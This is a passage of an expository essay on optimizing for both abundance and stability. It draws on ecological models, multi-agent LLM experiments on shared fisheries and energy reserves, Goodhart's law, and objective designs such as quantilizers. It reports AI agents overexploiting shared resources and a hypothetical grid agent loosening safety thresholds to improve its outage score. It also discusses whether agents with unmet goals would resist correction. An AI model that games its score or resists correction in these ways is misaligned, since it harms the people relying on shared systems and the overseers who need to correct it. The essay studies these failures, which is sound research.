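Some researchers propose short planning horizons as a safety measure, because they make an agent less able to carry out a long scheme to game its reward. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues point out that a group of such agents can still do long-term damage through a resource they share. Each household's request was small and within the rules, so checking responses one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

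### Earlier and newer tests with a shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) had already found that groups of language-model agents tend to exhaust a shared resource. In its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river.

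Five agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If they try to take 12 each, the lake falls from 100 tons to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and in the third month they empty it. Over a year, the sustainable catch gives each agent 120 tons, while emptying a full lake at once gives each only 20, so even a purely selfish agent has a strong reason to want restraint.

Most of the 2024 models still failed. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3% of runs. More than half of the models in the main comparison exhausted it in about the first month. Piatti and colleagues attribute this largely to the models' inability to work out how a catch affects the whole group in the long term. When they prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way, the resource lasted significantly longer. Conversation also reduced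 overuse by 21%. But when a newcomer told to maximize its own profit joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell to 33.3%.

*[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the original findings, including the advantage of larger models. The short-horizon explanation also has some experimental support. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a resource better than short-sighted ones.

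Newer models do better when fish are plentiful, but still fail under scarcity. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a version of the fishery with eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of the five agents needed 7 fish a round. An agent that caught fewer drew on its savings, and one that ran out left the game for good. In some runs, the agents could also write laws as short computer programs and vote on them.

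Rehm's three settings differ in how far the lake's capacity shrinks. Dividing the agents' total need of 35 by the largest catch the lake can sustain at its final capacity gives a ratio like the one for the energy reserve. A fishery counts as lasting if at least one agent is left after all 12 rounds.

| Final capacity | Need divided by largest steady catch | Lasted without laws | Lasted with laws |
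|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 72.5% | 85.0% |
| 65 | 1.08 | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| 56 | 1.25 | 20.0% | 25.0% |

This is only roughly similar to the energy reserve. In the setting that ends at 65, the agents can catch enough extra fish in the early rounds to exactly cover the later shortage, so they could all have survived by saving fish in time. In the setting that ends at 56, the lake can't feed five agents even with perfect restraint, so keeping every agent alive conflicts with preserving the fishery unless the group has other resources.

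In the harshest setting, extended reasoning and a starting treasury of 100 units each raised the share of runs that finished without anyone starving from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successes with reasoning depended on removing members, whereas in ten of the eleven successes with a treasury, all five members stayed and shared the savings. Without either change, the agents often drafted laws to remove a member but almost never passed them. When the preview of a law named the member who would be removed, the law passed only 1.6% of the time. Some of these groups failed even though an agent had proposed a way to reduce demand, so poor foresight can't fully explain the failures.

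### Two needs that don't compete

The shared reserve and the fishery both link one goal to another through a limited resource. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, a paper they revised in 2026, also gave agents goals with no such link. They tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on four tasks, with ten trials of 100 steps each:

- *Sustainable harvest.* The agent harvests potatoes, which regrow faster if it leaves more of them. The prompt asks for the best rewards and for a harvest without large swings, which is close to asking for abundance and stability.
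- *One bounded need.* The agent eats to keep one internal level near a target while random changes disturb it.
- *Two bounded needs.* The agent does the same for two independent levels, with unlimited food for each.
- *Two unlimited goals.* The agent divides up to 10 units a step between two goals, and the reward for each further unit shrinks as the total for that goal grows.

The agents generally managed one bounded need well. With two, they often controlled both for a while and then began to eat far too much for one of them. In one trial, the first level ended 10,978 units from its target, an average of about 110 units of error per step, while the other stayed near its target. After every step, the agent received a text report of its rewards, which fell as the first level moved away from its target. It could have answered 0 for the overfed need at any time.

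This failure came from the agent rather than from its goals. Eating for one need didn't affect the other, and the food could not run out. Both levels could be on target at once, so the Pareto frontier is a single point and there was no trade-off to misjudge. In the terms used for the deer herd, the agent failed to follow a correctly stated goal. The shared reserve, by contrast, involved a real conflict, which the agents also handled badly.

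*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports milder failures in the harvest task. One model let the potatoes reach their maximum number and then harvested too few, often switching between harvest amounts for no good reason. The other harvested too many, which slowed regrowth but never wiped the potatoes out.

With two unlimited goals, both models frequently put everything into one, which was a poor choice because each additional unit toward a goal earned less than the one before. For example, if the reward for each goal were the square root of the total collected, collecting 1,000 units for one goal would earn 31.6, while collecting 500 for each would earn 44.7 in total. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that it is better to balance the two goals improved the results considerably, though some trials still failed after a balanced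 start.

Averaging across runs can hide this kind of failure. If an agent overfeeds the first need in one run and the second need in another, the average errors for the two needs look similar. The failures also began at different steps, so an averaged curve shows a gradual decline even though each run changed suddenly. Pihlakas and colleagues therefore recommend reading the logs of individual runs.

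### Why a bounded need might run away

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several explanations, including self-imitation. A language model predicts text that fits what came before, and after 50 steps most of that text is its own earlier answers. It may then continue the pattern in those answers instead of returning to the instructions. A later revision of *BioBlue* makes this its main hypothesis. Self-imitation accounts well for the pointless alternation in the harvest task. It could also explain runaway eating if a few large answers in a row establish a pattern. One model ate more at each step, so it would have to be continuing a trend and not just repeating a number.

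Training may also have given the models a habit of maximizing. Reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better, and a model that loses track of a task may fall back on getting more of something. The way developers combine goals in training may contribute too. If they add up the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, for example, a large gain on one can make up for a loss on the other, so the model may not learn to keep both at a reasonable level. Pihlakas and colleagues also suggest that a long, repetitive task could shift the model's internal state in a way that resembles stress or boredom in people.

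The models mostly succeeded at the one-need task, which was just as long and repetitive. Length and boredom alone therefore can't explain the failures, and self-imitation alone doesn't explain why the bad pattern starts only when there are two goals. The later revision leaves that question open. Running out of memory is also an unlikely cause, since the failures came long before the text reached the models' length limit. Pihlakas and colleagues cite a similar finding from a simulated vending-machine business, where breakdowns had no clear connection with when the models reached that limit.

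Pihlakas and Kuriakose call these failures "single-objective maximisation", a phrase that fits some trials better than others. In the trial that ended 10,978 units off target, the agent kept looking after the other need. The three authors themselves report that the models neglected one of the needs only sometimes.

### Small models and bare prompts

The two BioBlue models date from 2024 and were small even then, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current models. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) provides some evidence on newer ones. It tested whether agents told to maximize a fictional hedge fund's profits would keep to that goal under pressure to pursue others. Recent models usually did. But when the researchers gave them a history in which weaker agents had already drifted from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it. Newer models may therefore be less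 likely to start a bad pattern but not much better at leaving one. That supports the self-imitation hypothesis, although a trading goal is unlike a pair of bounded needs.

The energy study's models were recent in 2026, so their age is a weaker objection here, but two of the three were reduced versions built for speed and low cost. Gemini improved with more reasoning, which suggests that a stronger model might preserve the reserve. GPT's and Grok's results show that more reasoning doesn't guarantee it.

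The prompts were also sparse. In BioBlue, the agent had to learn from its rewards how far each level was from its target, and the instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" could itself encourage excess. Adding one sentence about balance improved the results, which suggests that some of the failures came from the wording. Pihlakas and colleagues reply that better prompts would only hide the symptoms. But a prompt that worked reliably would be enough for somebody who has to run such an agent. The trials that failed despite the added sentence are stronger evidence against relying on prompts.

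In the energy study, the missing history may have mattered more than the wording. An agent given only tonight's reserve level can't detect a ten-night decline, whereas a real operator would have a record of it. The households also had no way to agree on a limit. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues didn't test any remedy, so their results don't show how many failures a log of past reserve levels or a chance to talk would have prevented.

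These worlds are all simple simulations. The energy reserve follows a growth law chosen because the level at which the reserve refills fastest is known, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the law doesn't represent a physical battery system. Some of the failures are more telling in such simple worlds, because the agents had few variables to track and, in BioBlue, received a reward report at every step. But the simulations also lack safeguards that a real installation would normally have, such as an engineer who notices that a level is thousands of units too high.

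## What the cases share and where they differ

Abundance and stability meant something different in each of the seven cases, and the goals came into conflict at different points.

| Case | Abundance | Stability | Where the goals agreed | Where they parted | What pushed the system further |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | Number of predators | Return rate | Carrying capacity up to 1.43 | Above 1.43, with cycles above 3 | More food for the prey |
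| Random communities | Number of species | Return rate | Nowhere | From the start, with no stable equilibrium above 250 species | More species, or stronger interactions |
| Grassland plots | Total biomass | Temporal stability of that total | Sowing up to 16 species | When fertilizer raised the biomass | Yearly fertilizer |
| Fisheries | Yearly catch | Return rate of the stock | While a depleted stock grew to half its carrying capacity | Above half | Catches set close to the maximum |
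| Forests and lakes | Timber, living trees, clear water | Little change from year to year | Early years of control | As fuel, mature trees or phosphorus built up | Continued suppression of small disturbances |
| Forrester's world model | Population | Resources left and low pollution | After edits that cut each person's use | With the original coefficients | A search scored on one goal |
| Shared energy reserve | Electricity service now | Level of the reserve | Demand up to the largest refill | Demand above it | Households drawing whatever they lacked |

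In the second row, adding species increases diversity, which isn't the same as abundance, but richer food can push a community past the same threshold.

The predator–prey model and the fishery fit the definition of a hidden conflict most exactly. In both, a manager who keeps moving one setting in the same direction improves both goals at first and then only one. The cases differ in which goal starts to decline. In the predator–prey model, extra food keeps increasing predator abundance after the predators' return rate has started to fall, so an optimizer that maximizes abundance continues past the turning point. In the fishery, the long-run catch starts to fall, so an optimizer that maximizes only the catch stops at the turning point.

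### Why the goals come apart

The simplest cause of conflict is a single setting whose best value differs between the two goals. Suppose abundance peaks at one value, stability peaks at another, and each declines steadily on both sides of its peak. Raising the setting improves both goals when it is below both peaks, and lowering it improves both when it is above them. The goals conflict only between the peaks, where every change helps one and hurts the other. In the fishery, this range is a stock of 500 to 1,000 tonnes. May's random communities are most stable with the fewest species, so adding species never helps both goals.

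The cause is different in the grassland plots, where sowing made the total steadier but individual species less steady. This did not require pushing any setting too far. Maximizing the steadiness of the total does not protect any particular species, so an optimizer with that objective would let one disappear if another made up for the loss.

Deep discharge damages the energy reserve if it falls below a certain level. This limit matters only under scarcity, when the households need more than the reserve can replace. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also added up how far below this level the reserve ended each night. The total was zero for all three models when demand equalled the largest refill. When demand was 20% higher, the totals averaged 117 to 202 kilowatt-hours per run.

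Forest and lake managers gained stability in the short term but increased the risk later. That risk can grow even under an unchanged policy, because fuel accumulates or trees mature. Putting out every fire would look like the better policy after two years, but might not after forty. A fixed fishing quota near the maximum combines this problem with the conflict between catch and recovery, because the stock absorbs the whole shortfall in every bad year.

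### Conflicts that are absent or avoidable

The table leaves out the BioBlue agents that had to manage two bounded needs, because nothing in that task made the needs compete. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the agent 1 point for each unit it ate. Once a level was more than 10 units above its target, they deducted 10 points for each unit of excess at every step. In the trial with the worst runaway level, the agent made a choice that no weighting of the two needs could justify. At step 99 it ate 325 units, which earned it 325 points, but it ended the step 10,984 units above target and lost 109,840 points.

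Elsewhere, the system was not yet on the Pareto frontier, so managers could make progress on both goals without choosing between them. An overfished stock is the clearest example. At Cedar Creek, sowing more species increased both biomass and its temporal stability. Even when managers must choose, stability can require only a small sacrifice in the other goal, as with the cap on the sablefish catch. They can also try to move the frontier, as Tian's search did in simulation. If such a change works in practice, it can be worth more than any compromise on the old frontier.

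### How stronger optimization affects the second goal

Goodhart's law began as a warning by the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, that a relationship found in past data tends to break down when somebody uses it for control. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of exams. Marks normally track what students know, but if enough depends on the marks, some students will cheat, which raises their marks without adding to their knowledge.

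Hard optimization of one goal can damage the others, but they may also just improve less than the goal being optimized. People often take the law to mean that damage is inevitable. Suppose a planner compares many plans for a reserve and picks the one with the highest abundance. Across the plans, abundance and stability are each normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8 or 0.2. The figures below are averages for the winning plan, in standard deviations above the average plan.

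| Plans compared | Abundance | Stability, correlation 0.8 | Stability, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 0.65 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.89 | 0.97 |

With a correlation of 0.8, stability keeps rising even as the gap between the two goals grows from 0.31 to 0.97. It also rises when the correlation is only 0.2. With a negative correlation, stability would fall from the start, and ordinary records would probably show the conflict. A relationship that stays the same over the whole range therefore can't produce a hidden conflict.

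*Photons = Tokens* (2026) analyses the same kind of selection for a score that equals the true goal plus random noise. The gain in the score from picking the best of N candidates grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N), so squaring the number of candidates, from a million to a trillion, multiplies the gain by only about 1.4. If the score's correlation with the goal is 0.8, 64% of the gain is real and 36% is noise. This agrees with the 0.8 in the table, because the score's standard deviation is 1.25 times the goal's and 0.64 × 1.25 = 0.8. With stronger optimization the real gain keeps growing but its share of the total stays the same, so the paper's conclusion that only a better measure helps is true of the share but not of the real gain.

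Stability falls only if the most abundant plans are less stable on average than somewhat less abundant ones. A turning point can cause this even if abundance and stability were closely correlated before it, as in the feeding example. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that a correlation among observed outcomes doesn't establish what will happen when somebody chooses a policy to maximize one of the quantities. It adds that stronger optimization doesn't always make the other quantity worse.

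A shared limit can make stability fall even when no action starts to harm it. Suppose that each unit of money a warden spends on feed adds 3 to abundance and 1 to stability, while each unit spent on shelter adds 1 to abundance and 3 to stability. A planner that follows the steepest increase in abundance spends three units on feed for every one on shelter. When a budget of 10 runs out, abundance is 25 and stability is 15. The planner can then raise abundance only by moving money from shelter to feed, until all 10 units are on feed, abundance is 30 and stability is 10. Both kinds of spending add to stability, but it falls because each unit moved to feed adds less stability than it did when spent on shelter.

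Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning in much this way. The possible policies form a many-sided shape, and the agent improves its score by moving through it. If the score and the true goal point in broadly similar directions, the agent does better on both at first. When it reaches a wall of the shape, it has to turn and move along the wall, which may still raise the score but make the agent do worse on the true goal.

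Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids and branching trees. They drew a true goal and a second goal at random, blended them in different proportions to make scores of varying accuracy, and optimized each score with increasing strength. Performance on the true goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Because the goals were random and the worlds small, that figure is weak evidence of how often real objectives fail, but it shows that a fall is neither rare nor inevitable. They also cite a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who optimized a language model against a learned score. True performance again rose and then fell, but the fall was less steep when the scoring model was larger or had learned from more data.

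Measurement errors can also produce a fall if a few of them are enormous. Suppose one deer count in 10,000 comes from a faulty camera that adds thousands of animals. A planner that compares ten plans will almost never encounter a faulty count, and will usually pick a plan with a large herd. A planner that compares a million will encounter about a hundred, and will pick the plan with the biggest error, whose real herd is probably about average. Maier and colleagues found that optimization stays useful if extreme values are more common in the goal than in the error. As they become more common in the error, further optimization first becomes useless and then harmful.

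### Goals left out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when leaving a goal out of an objective leads to harm. Their model assumes the following:

- People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The score includes only some of the attributes and always rises with each of those.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so that at the limit, more of one requires less of another.
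- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The optimizer keeps going until the score is as high as it can be, or rises forever.

If the world settles into a final state under these assumptions, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly and use what that freed to raise an attribute in the score, so the state would not have maximized the score.

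The outcome isn't necessarily bad. Suppose people value two attributes equally at every level, and the optimizer can always exchange one unit of the omitted attribute for one unit of the other. Shifting 100 units leaves total value unchanged. Now suppose each unit lost is worth 2 and each unit gained is worth 1. Shifting 100 units then lowers total value by 100, and the loss has no limit unless the omitted attribute reaches its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the exact condition for unlimited harm. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns are the typical reason for this. The result doesn't depend on which attributes the designers omit or how the optimizer searches. It doesn't hold if the optimizer leaves the omitted attributes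 alone or if people keep revising the score.

Whether the theorem applies to an ecosystem depends mostly on the shared limit. An agency that controls fishing effort to maximize the long-run catch leaves stability out of its score, but it doesn't drive the return rate to its minimum. It stops at a stock of 500 tonnes, because a smaller and less stable stock would yield fewer fish. The theorem assumes that giving up more stability would still raise the score, which isn't true here. That assumption fits the predator–prey model much better, because more food keeps increasing the number of predators at equilibrium. The theorem doesn't cover a score that includes both abundance and stability.

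In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a designer would have to put into a score to make it safe for a very capable agent. They consider scores that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. They argue that because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, the score has to rank good outcomes correctly across a huge number of possibilities, most of which will turn out to be unreachable.

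In Marklund and colleagues' simplest model, suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million is reachable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. The score must then contain at least 2.3 million bits of information about what the designer wants. That is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photo files. They reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome, such as everything that will happen to a company's software, could take terabytes, and that a sufficient plan might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

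The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a lake with 1,000 trout is good would tell you nothing about a lake with 999. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Someone who wants an abundant and stable reserve has much simpler preferences. If only abundance and stability mattered, a formula with one weight could rank every outcome. The theorem is more relevant to the other things people want from the reserve but haven't mentioned.

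Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer supplies, some score will give better results than acting without any knowledge of the world or of what the designer wants, provided optimization is suitably limited. They show that a suitable limit exists, but not how to find it.

### How far ecology applies to AI

Much of the mathematics also applies outside ecology. Two goals can peak at different settings in a factory as easily as in a fishery, and the total value of an investment portfolio can be steadier than the value of its parts. Helbing and Balietti (2010), in *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics*, cite stop-and-go traffic and crowd disasters as systems where people each pursue their own best outcome but the best overall state is unstable. Delayed reactions alone can cause the instability, much as predators' slow response does in ecosystems.

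Helbing and Balietti also split economists' belief in market equilibrium into four assumptions: an equilibrium exists, it is the only one, it is stable, and the market returns to it instantly. The ecological cases show how the last three can fail. A lake can have two equilibria, predator and prey populations can swing away from equilibrium when the prey have more food, and a heavily fished stock can take decades to recover. Someone who deploys an AI system to manage a market or a power grid would have to check the same assumptions.

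Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that runs software for an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that begin when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces small outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The case has the same structure as putting out every mild fire, though it involves no organisms.

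Other parts of the ecological cases depend on reproduction. Fish stocks regrow from the fish that boats leave behind, so catching too many today reduces the supply for years. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues suggest that agents could similarly overuse shared computing capacity, emergency reserves and infrastructure with usage limits. The comparison works better for emergency reserves than for computers. A cluster that is fully busy today can be just as available tomorrow, so overuse usually lengthens the queue without shrinking the cluster. Extinction is another difference, because engineers can often restore software from a backup but nobody can restore a lost species that way.

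Ecosystems also have no objective of their own. *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance* (2025) gave one to a simulated species in a world where species beat one another in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors. The species learned by trial and error. Its reward was its population density, but it received −1 if the density fell below a small threshold. It had to balance its own growth against the survival of the ecosystem only because its reward included this penalty for collapse.

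Ecology's simplest models often fail in the field, as the predator–prey model does in most enriched lakes, and an AI designer who relied on the simplest model would probably predict too many collapses. This is a good reason not to use ecological results to estimate how often AI systems will fail. It is a weaker objection to using them as examples of how two goals can conflict, because one well-understood example is enough to show that such a conflict is possible.

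The language-model experiments also give little support to the idea that stronger optimization causes the damage. In the energy study, the agents emptied a reserve that the calculated planner preserved, and in BioBlue the agents failed to follow rewards that already favored the right behavior. Both failures look more like poor optimization than excessive optimization. Mathematical models, including the fishery, the feeding example and the simulated worlds of Karwowski and colleagues, provide better evidence that thorough optimization can sacrifice stability.

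Pihlakas and Kuriakose draw better goals as well as warnings from biology. An organism keeps quantities such as its temperature within a range, and too much is as harmful as too little. They think AI systems should treat some of their goals the same way. But evolution set the body's target temperature, whereas people who manage a lake or a forest have to decide how many fish or trees are enough.

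## Writing a long-term objective that names both goals

The author of an instruction such as "keep the pond abundant and stable" should settle six questions that the cases raise:

- *Abundance of what?* In the predator–prey model, extra food raised the predator equilibrium but not that of the prey.
- *Which kind of stability?* Bacterial communities in a poor medium were steadier than those in a rich one, but much easier to invade.
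- *Of the whole or of its parts?* Sowing more species at Cedar Creek steadied the total biomass and made each species less steady.
- *Against which disturbances?* A lake near its tipping point recovers from a little extra phosphorus, but not from a storm that washes in a lot.
- *Over what period?* Spraying kept New Brunswick's trees green for years while the forest stayed mature enough to feed an outbreak. The author also has to decide how much later years count, since that alone determined whether selfish households preserved their energy reserve in the calculated benchmarks.
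- *What may the optimizer change?* Tian's search removed most of the conflict between population and resources by editing how much each person uses, which a real manager can't simply decree.

Even after answering all six, the author still has to choose a formula that combines the two goals.

### Six objectives for one pond

The predator–prey model shows how much the form of the objective matters. The optimizer sets K, the carrying capacity for prey. Abundance is the number of predators at equilibrium, and stability is the rate of return to equilibrium. This rate peaks at K = 1.43 and reaches zero at K = 3.

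| Objective | Chosen K | Predators | Return rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most predators | No limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches −0.25 |
| Predators + 2 × return rate | No limit | Approaches 2 | Approaches −0.25 |
| Predators + 3 × return rate | 1.43 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Most predators, return rate above 0 | 2.99 | 1.33 | 0.0008 |
| Most predators, return rate at least 0.1 | 2.14 | 1.07 | 0.10 |
| Predators × return rate | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

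The predator equilibrium, 2(1 − 1/K), rises with K, so an optimizer that maximizes only this value will keep raising K even after the populations begin to cycle.

Adding the return rate to the score doesn't necessarily help. Above K = 1.43 the return rate is (3 − K)/(4K), which equals 0.5 − 0.375P, where P is the number of predators. Each additional unit of predators therefore costs exactly 0.375 of return rate, whatever the starting point. If the return rate has weight w, the score is

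P + w(0.5 − 0.375P) = 0.5w + (1 − 0.375w)P.

When w is below 8/3, or about 2.67, more predators always raise the score and K grows without limit. When w is above 8/3, fewer predators raise the score, so the optimizer lowers K to 1.43 and stops there, because below that both goals get worse. At exactly 8/3, every K from 1.43 up scores the same. No weight makes K = 2 the only best setting. Someone who raised the weight gradually from 0 to 2.6 would see no effect, and at 2.7 K would drop to 1.43. In the feeding example, a weighted sum could select settings in the middle because each further unit of abundance reduced stability by more than the one before. Here the frontier is a straight line, so each unit reduces stability by the same amount.

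*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result about objectives that name every goal but trade them off at the wrong rate. If the possible outcomes are bounded, every point on the Pareto frontier maximizes some score that rises with every goal. In the paper's example, an agent runs a restaurant with accurate data on meals served and customer satisfaction. Its score can increase with both and still be highest where it sacrifices satisfaction completely for more meals. The proof shows that such scores exist, but it doesn't show that a careful author is likely to write one. It also implies that the harm is no worse than at the worst point on the frontier, which is a good reason to rule out the unacceptable parts of the frontier before choosing weights.

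A floor on the return rate does this, but its level matters. If the rate only has to be above zero, an optimizer that adjusts K in steps of 0.01 chooses 2.99. The pond is stable there, but a disturbance takes about 2,750 units of time to shrink to a tenth of its original size. With a floor of 0.1, the largest permitted K solves 3 − K = 0.4K, which gives 2.14, and a disturbance shrinks to a tenth in about 23 units. The optimizer goes to the limit in both cases, so the floor should be a level that people would be content to live with permanently, not one that barely avoids disaster.

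Maximizing the product of the two goals avoids both extremes. The product P(0.5 − 0.375P) is zero when there are no predators and when P = 4/3, where the return rate is zero. It peaks halfway between, at P = 2/3, which corresponds to K = 1.5. Counting predators in dozens wouldn't change this answer, whereas a weighted sum would need a new weight to keep the same answer. But the answer does depend on where each goal's zero point is set, so that choice has much the same effect as a weight. For example, if only predators above a minimum of 0.6 contribute to the score, the product is highest at K = 1.94.

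### Diminishing returns

An author who wants a middle setting can use a concave score, in which each further unit of a goal adds less than the one before. One such score is log P + k log R, where R is the return rate and k its weight. With k = 1, it has the same best setting as the product, K = 1.5. With k = 0.5 the best setting is K = 1.8, and with k = 0.25 it is K = 2.14, the same as with the floor of 0.1. Small changes in the weight now cause small changes in the pond, so people can adjust it by trial and error. The logarithm also falls without limit as the return rate approaches zero, which keeps the optimizer away from K = 3.

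However, both goals remain open-ended. If a new kind of feed made predators much easier to produce, a large enough gain in their number would still justify some loss of stability. The logarithm is also only one of many concave curves, and others would lead to different settings.

### Target ranges

Exceeding a target range also counts as a failure. Roland Pihlakas, who also worked on BioBlue, argues for such goals in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. Homeostasis is the biological term for keeping a quantity within such a range. Eating twice as much as usual doesn't make up for having nothing to drink, but in a weighted sum of food and water, the extra food would offset the missing water.

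Pihlakas suggests penalizing the square of each goal's distance from its target. Missing one target by 4 then gives a penalty of 16, while missing two targets by 2 each gives a total of only 8, so the agent works on whichever goal is furthest from its target. Suppose the pond should have 0.8 to 1.0 predators and a return rate of at least 0.12. Every K from 1.67 to 2 satisfies both requirements, and an agent that reaches this range has finished. The return rate needs only a minimum because recovering too quickly isn't a concern.

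Sometimes no setting meets both targets, as with 1.0 predators and a return rate of 0.2. If the penalty is the sum of the squared percentage shortfalls, the optimizer settles at K = 1.73, with predators 16% short and the return rate 8% short. That may be a reasonable compromise, but a goal far out of reach can dominate the agent's effort. Pihlakas warns that such a goal remains the furthest from being met however hard the agent works on it, so somebody may have to decide to abandon it.

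Pihlakas also argues that an agent with bounded goals has little reason to resist correction, because once it has met its targets it gains nothing by preventing people from setting new ones. This is plausible for an agent that has met its targets, but one still short of them could have as much reason as a maximizer to keep people from interrupting it. A bounded goal also doesn't guarantee bounded behavior, since the language models given two bounded needs still showed runaway behavior.

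A narrow range also carries an ecological risk, because penalizing every yearly deviation rewards the kind of smoothing that made lakes and fish stocks more fragile in simulations by Carpenter and colleagues. Whoever writes the objective can avoid this by making the range wide enough for natural swings or by applying it to an average over several years. Pihlakas describes a related timing problem, in which an agent that tried to keep hunger and thirst perfectly balanced at every moment would spend most of its time running between food and water.

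### Priority orderings

A strict priority ordering satisfies the most important goal first and uses the others only to break ties. If the first goal in the pond is to maximize the return rate, the optimizer chooses K = 1.43. Only that setting has the highest return rate, so the number of predators never affects the choice. The second goal can affect the choice only if the first has a level that counts as enough.

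Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, recommend a version with such a point. The system first removes every action that violates a constraint, then chooses among the rest by softer preferences. "Return rate at least 0.1, then as many predators as possible" has this form. They accept a weighted sum where the goals are measurable, comparable and stable across contexts, and where people may legitimately trade one for another. Privacy and helpfulness don't meet the last condition, because an AI assistant shouldn't be able to make up for a breach of privacy by being more helpful.

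Some mistakes come from what the objective leaves out, not from its weights. Suppose two ponds offer the same choice between a plan with more predators and one with a higher return rate, and each plan scores the same in both ponds. One pond contains the last population of a rare fish, so the safer plan is the right one there, while the risk is acceptable in the other. A score based only on predators and return rate must rank the plans the same way in both ponds, whatever the weights. Whoever writes the objective has to include the rare fish in the description of the problem.

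The main danger of strictly ordering goals is that the optimizer ignores losses in the lower priorities. Raising the floor on the return rate from 0.1 to 0.27 would reduce the number of predators by 43%, and such an optimizer would give that loss no weight. Pihlakas therefore advises giving high priority to every goal where an extreme loss would be unacceptable. Zhou and colleagues add that constraints can be so broad that a system refuses harmless requests, or too narrow to cover dangerous ones.

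### Settling for less than the best

Authors can also limit the search instead of changing the goals. A satisficer takes the first option that passes a threshold. If the threshold is 1.0 predators and the satisficer tries K upward from 1.2 in steps of 0.1, it stops at K = 2. If it starts at K = 10, it stops immediately, where the equilibrium has 1.8 predators but is unstable. A threshold on one goal therefore doesn't protect the other, and the result depends on the order of the search. A very demanding threshold also makes the satisficer act as an optimizer. *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing* (2021) points out that when the threshold lies between the best and second-best options, the agent keeps exploring until it finds the best one.

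Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), chooses a random high-scoring option instead of the first acceptable one. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those people would ordinarily take, ranks them by expected score, and picks at random from the top few percent.

Suppose a warden's past plans are spread evenly from K = 1.2 to 2.2, except for one reckless plan in a thousand with K = 10. An optimizer that ranks these plans by predator numbers always picks the reckless one. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% picks it 1% of the time, and otherwise chooses a K between about 2.1 and 2.2. Taylor proved that the expected harm from using the top 10% is at most ten times the expected harm from following the base distribution, whatever kind of harm the score overlooks.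 For the top 1%, the limit is a hundred times.

This guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is mostly safe. If the warden's plans had often gone up to K = 5, most of the quantilizer's choices would cause cycles. MIRI also notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Repetition can be dangerous in the pond too. If the warden increases the food sharply one year in ten, five such years in a row happen by chance about once in 100,000 five-year periods. A quantilizer that draws each year from the top 10% of the warden's choices, ranked by how many predators the food will support, would increase the food sharply every year.

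A satisficer may also build a maximizer because that seems the easiest way to pass its threshold. According to MIRI, a quantilizer can avoid this if handing the job to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution.

Researchers disagree about whether the protection justifies the loss in performance. Cross and colleagues favour quantilizers because the catastrophes in their model occur as optimization becomes extreme. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects limited optimization to sacrifice too much performance, since it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, not just where planning is dangerous. *MONA* (2025) raises the more practical objection that it is hard to judge what counts as good enough. The size of the loss probably depends on the shape of the frontier. It was small in the fishery, where a tiny cut in the catch left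 noticeably more fish in the sea.

### Scoring each run or the average of runs

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) gives an agent a set of acceptable values for several measures, without combining the measures into a single score. The agent must act so that the expected totals fall within that set. But an expected value can be acceptable even when no possible outcome is. If a plan leaves the pond with 1.8 predators in half of all runs and none in the other half, the average is 0.9, which is inside a range of 0.8 to 1.0.

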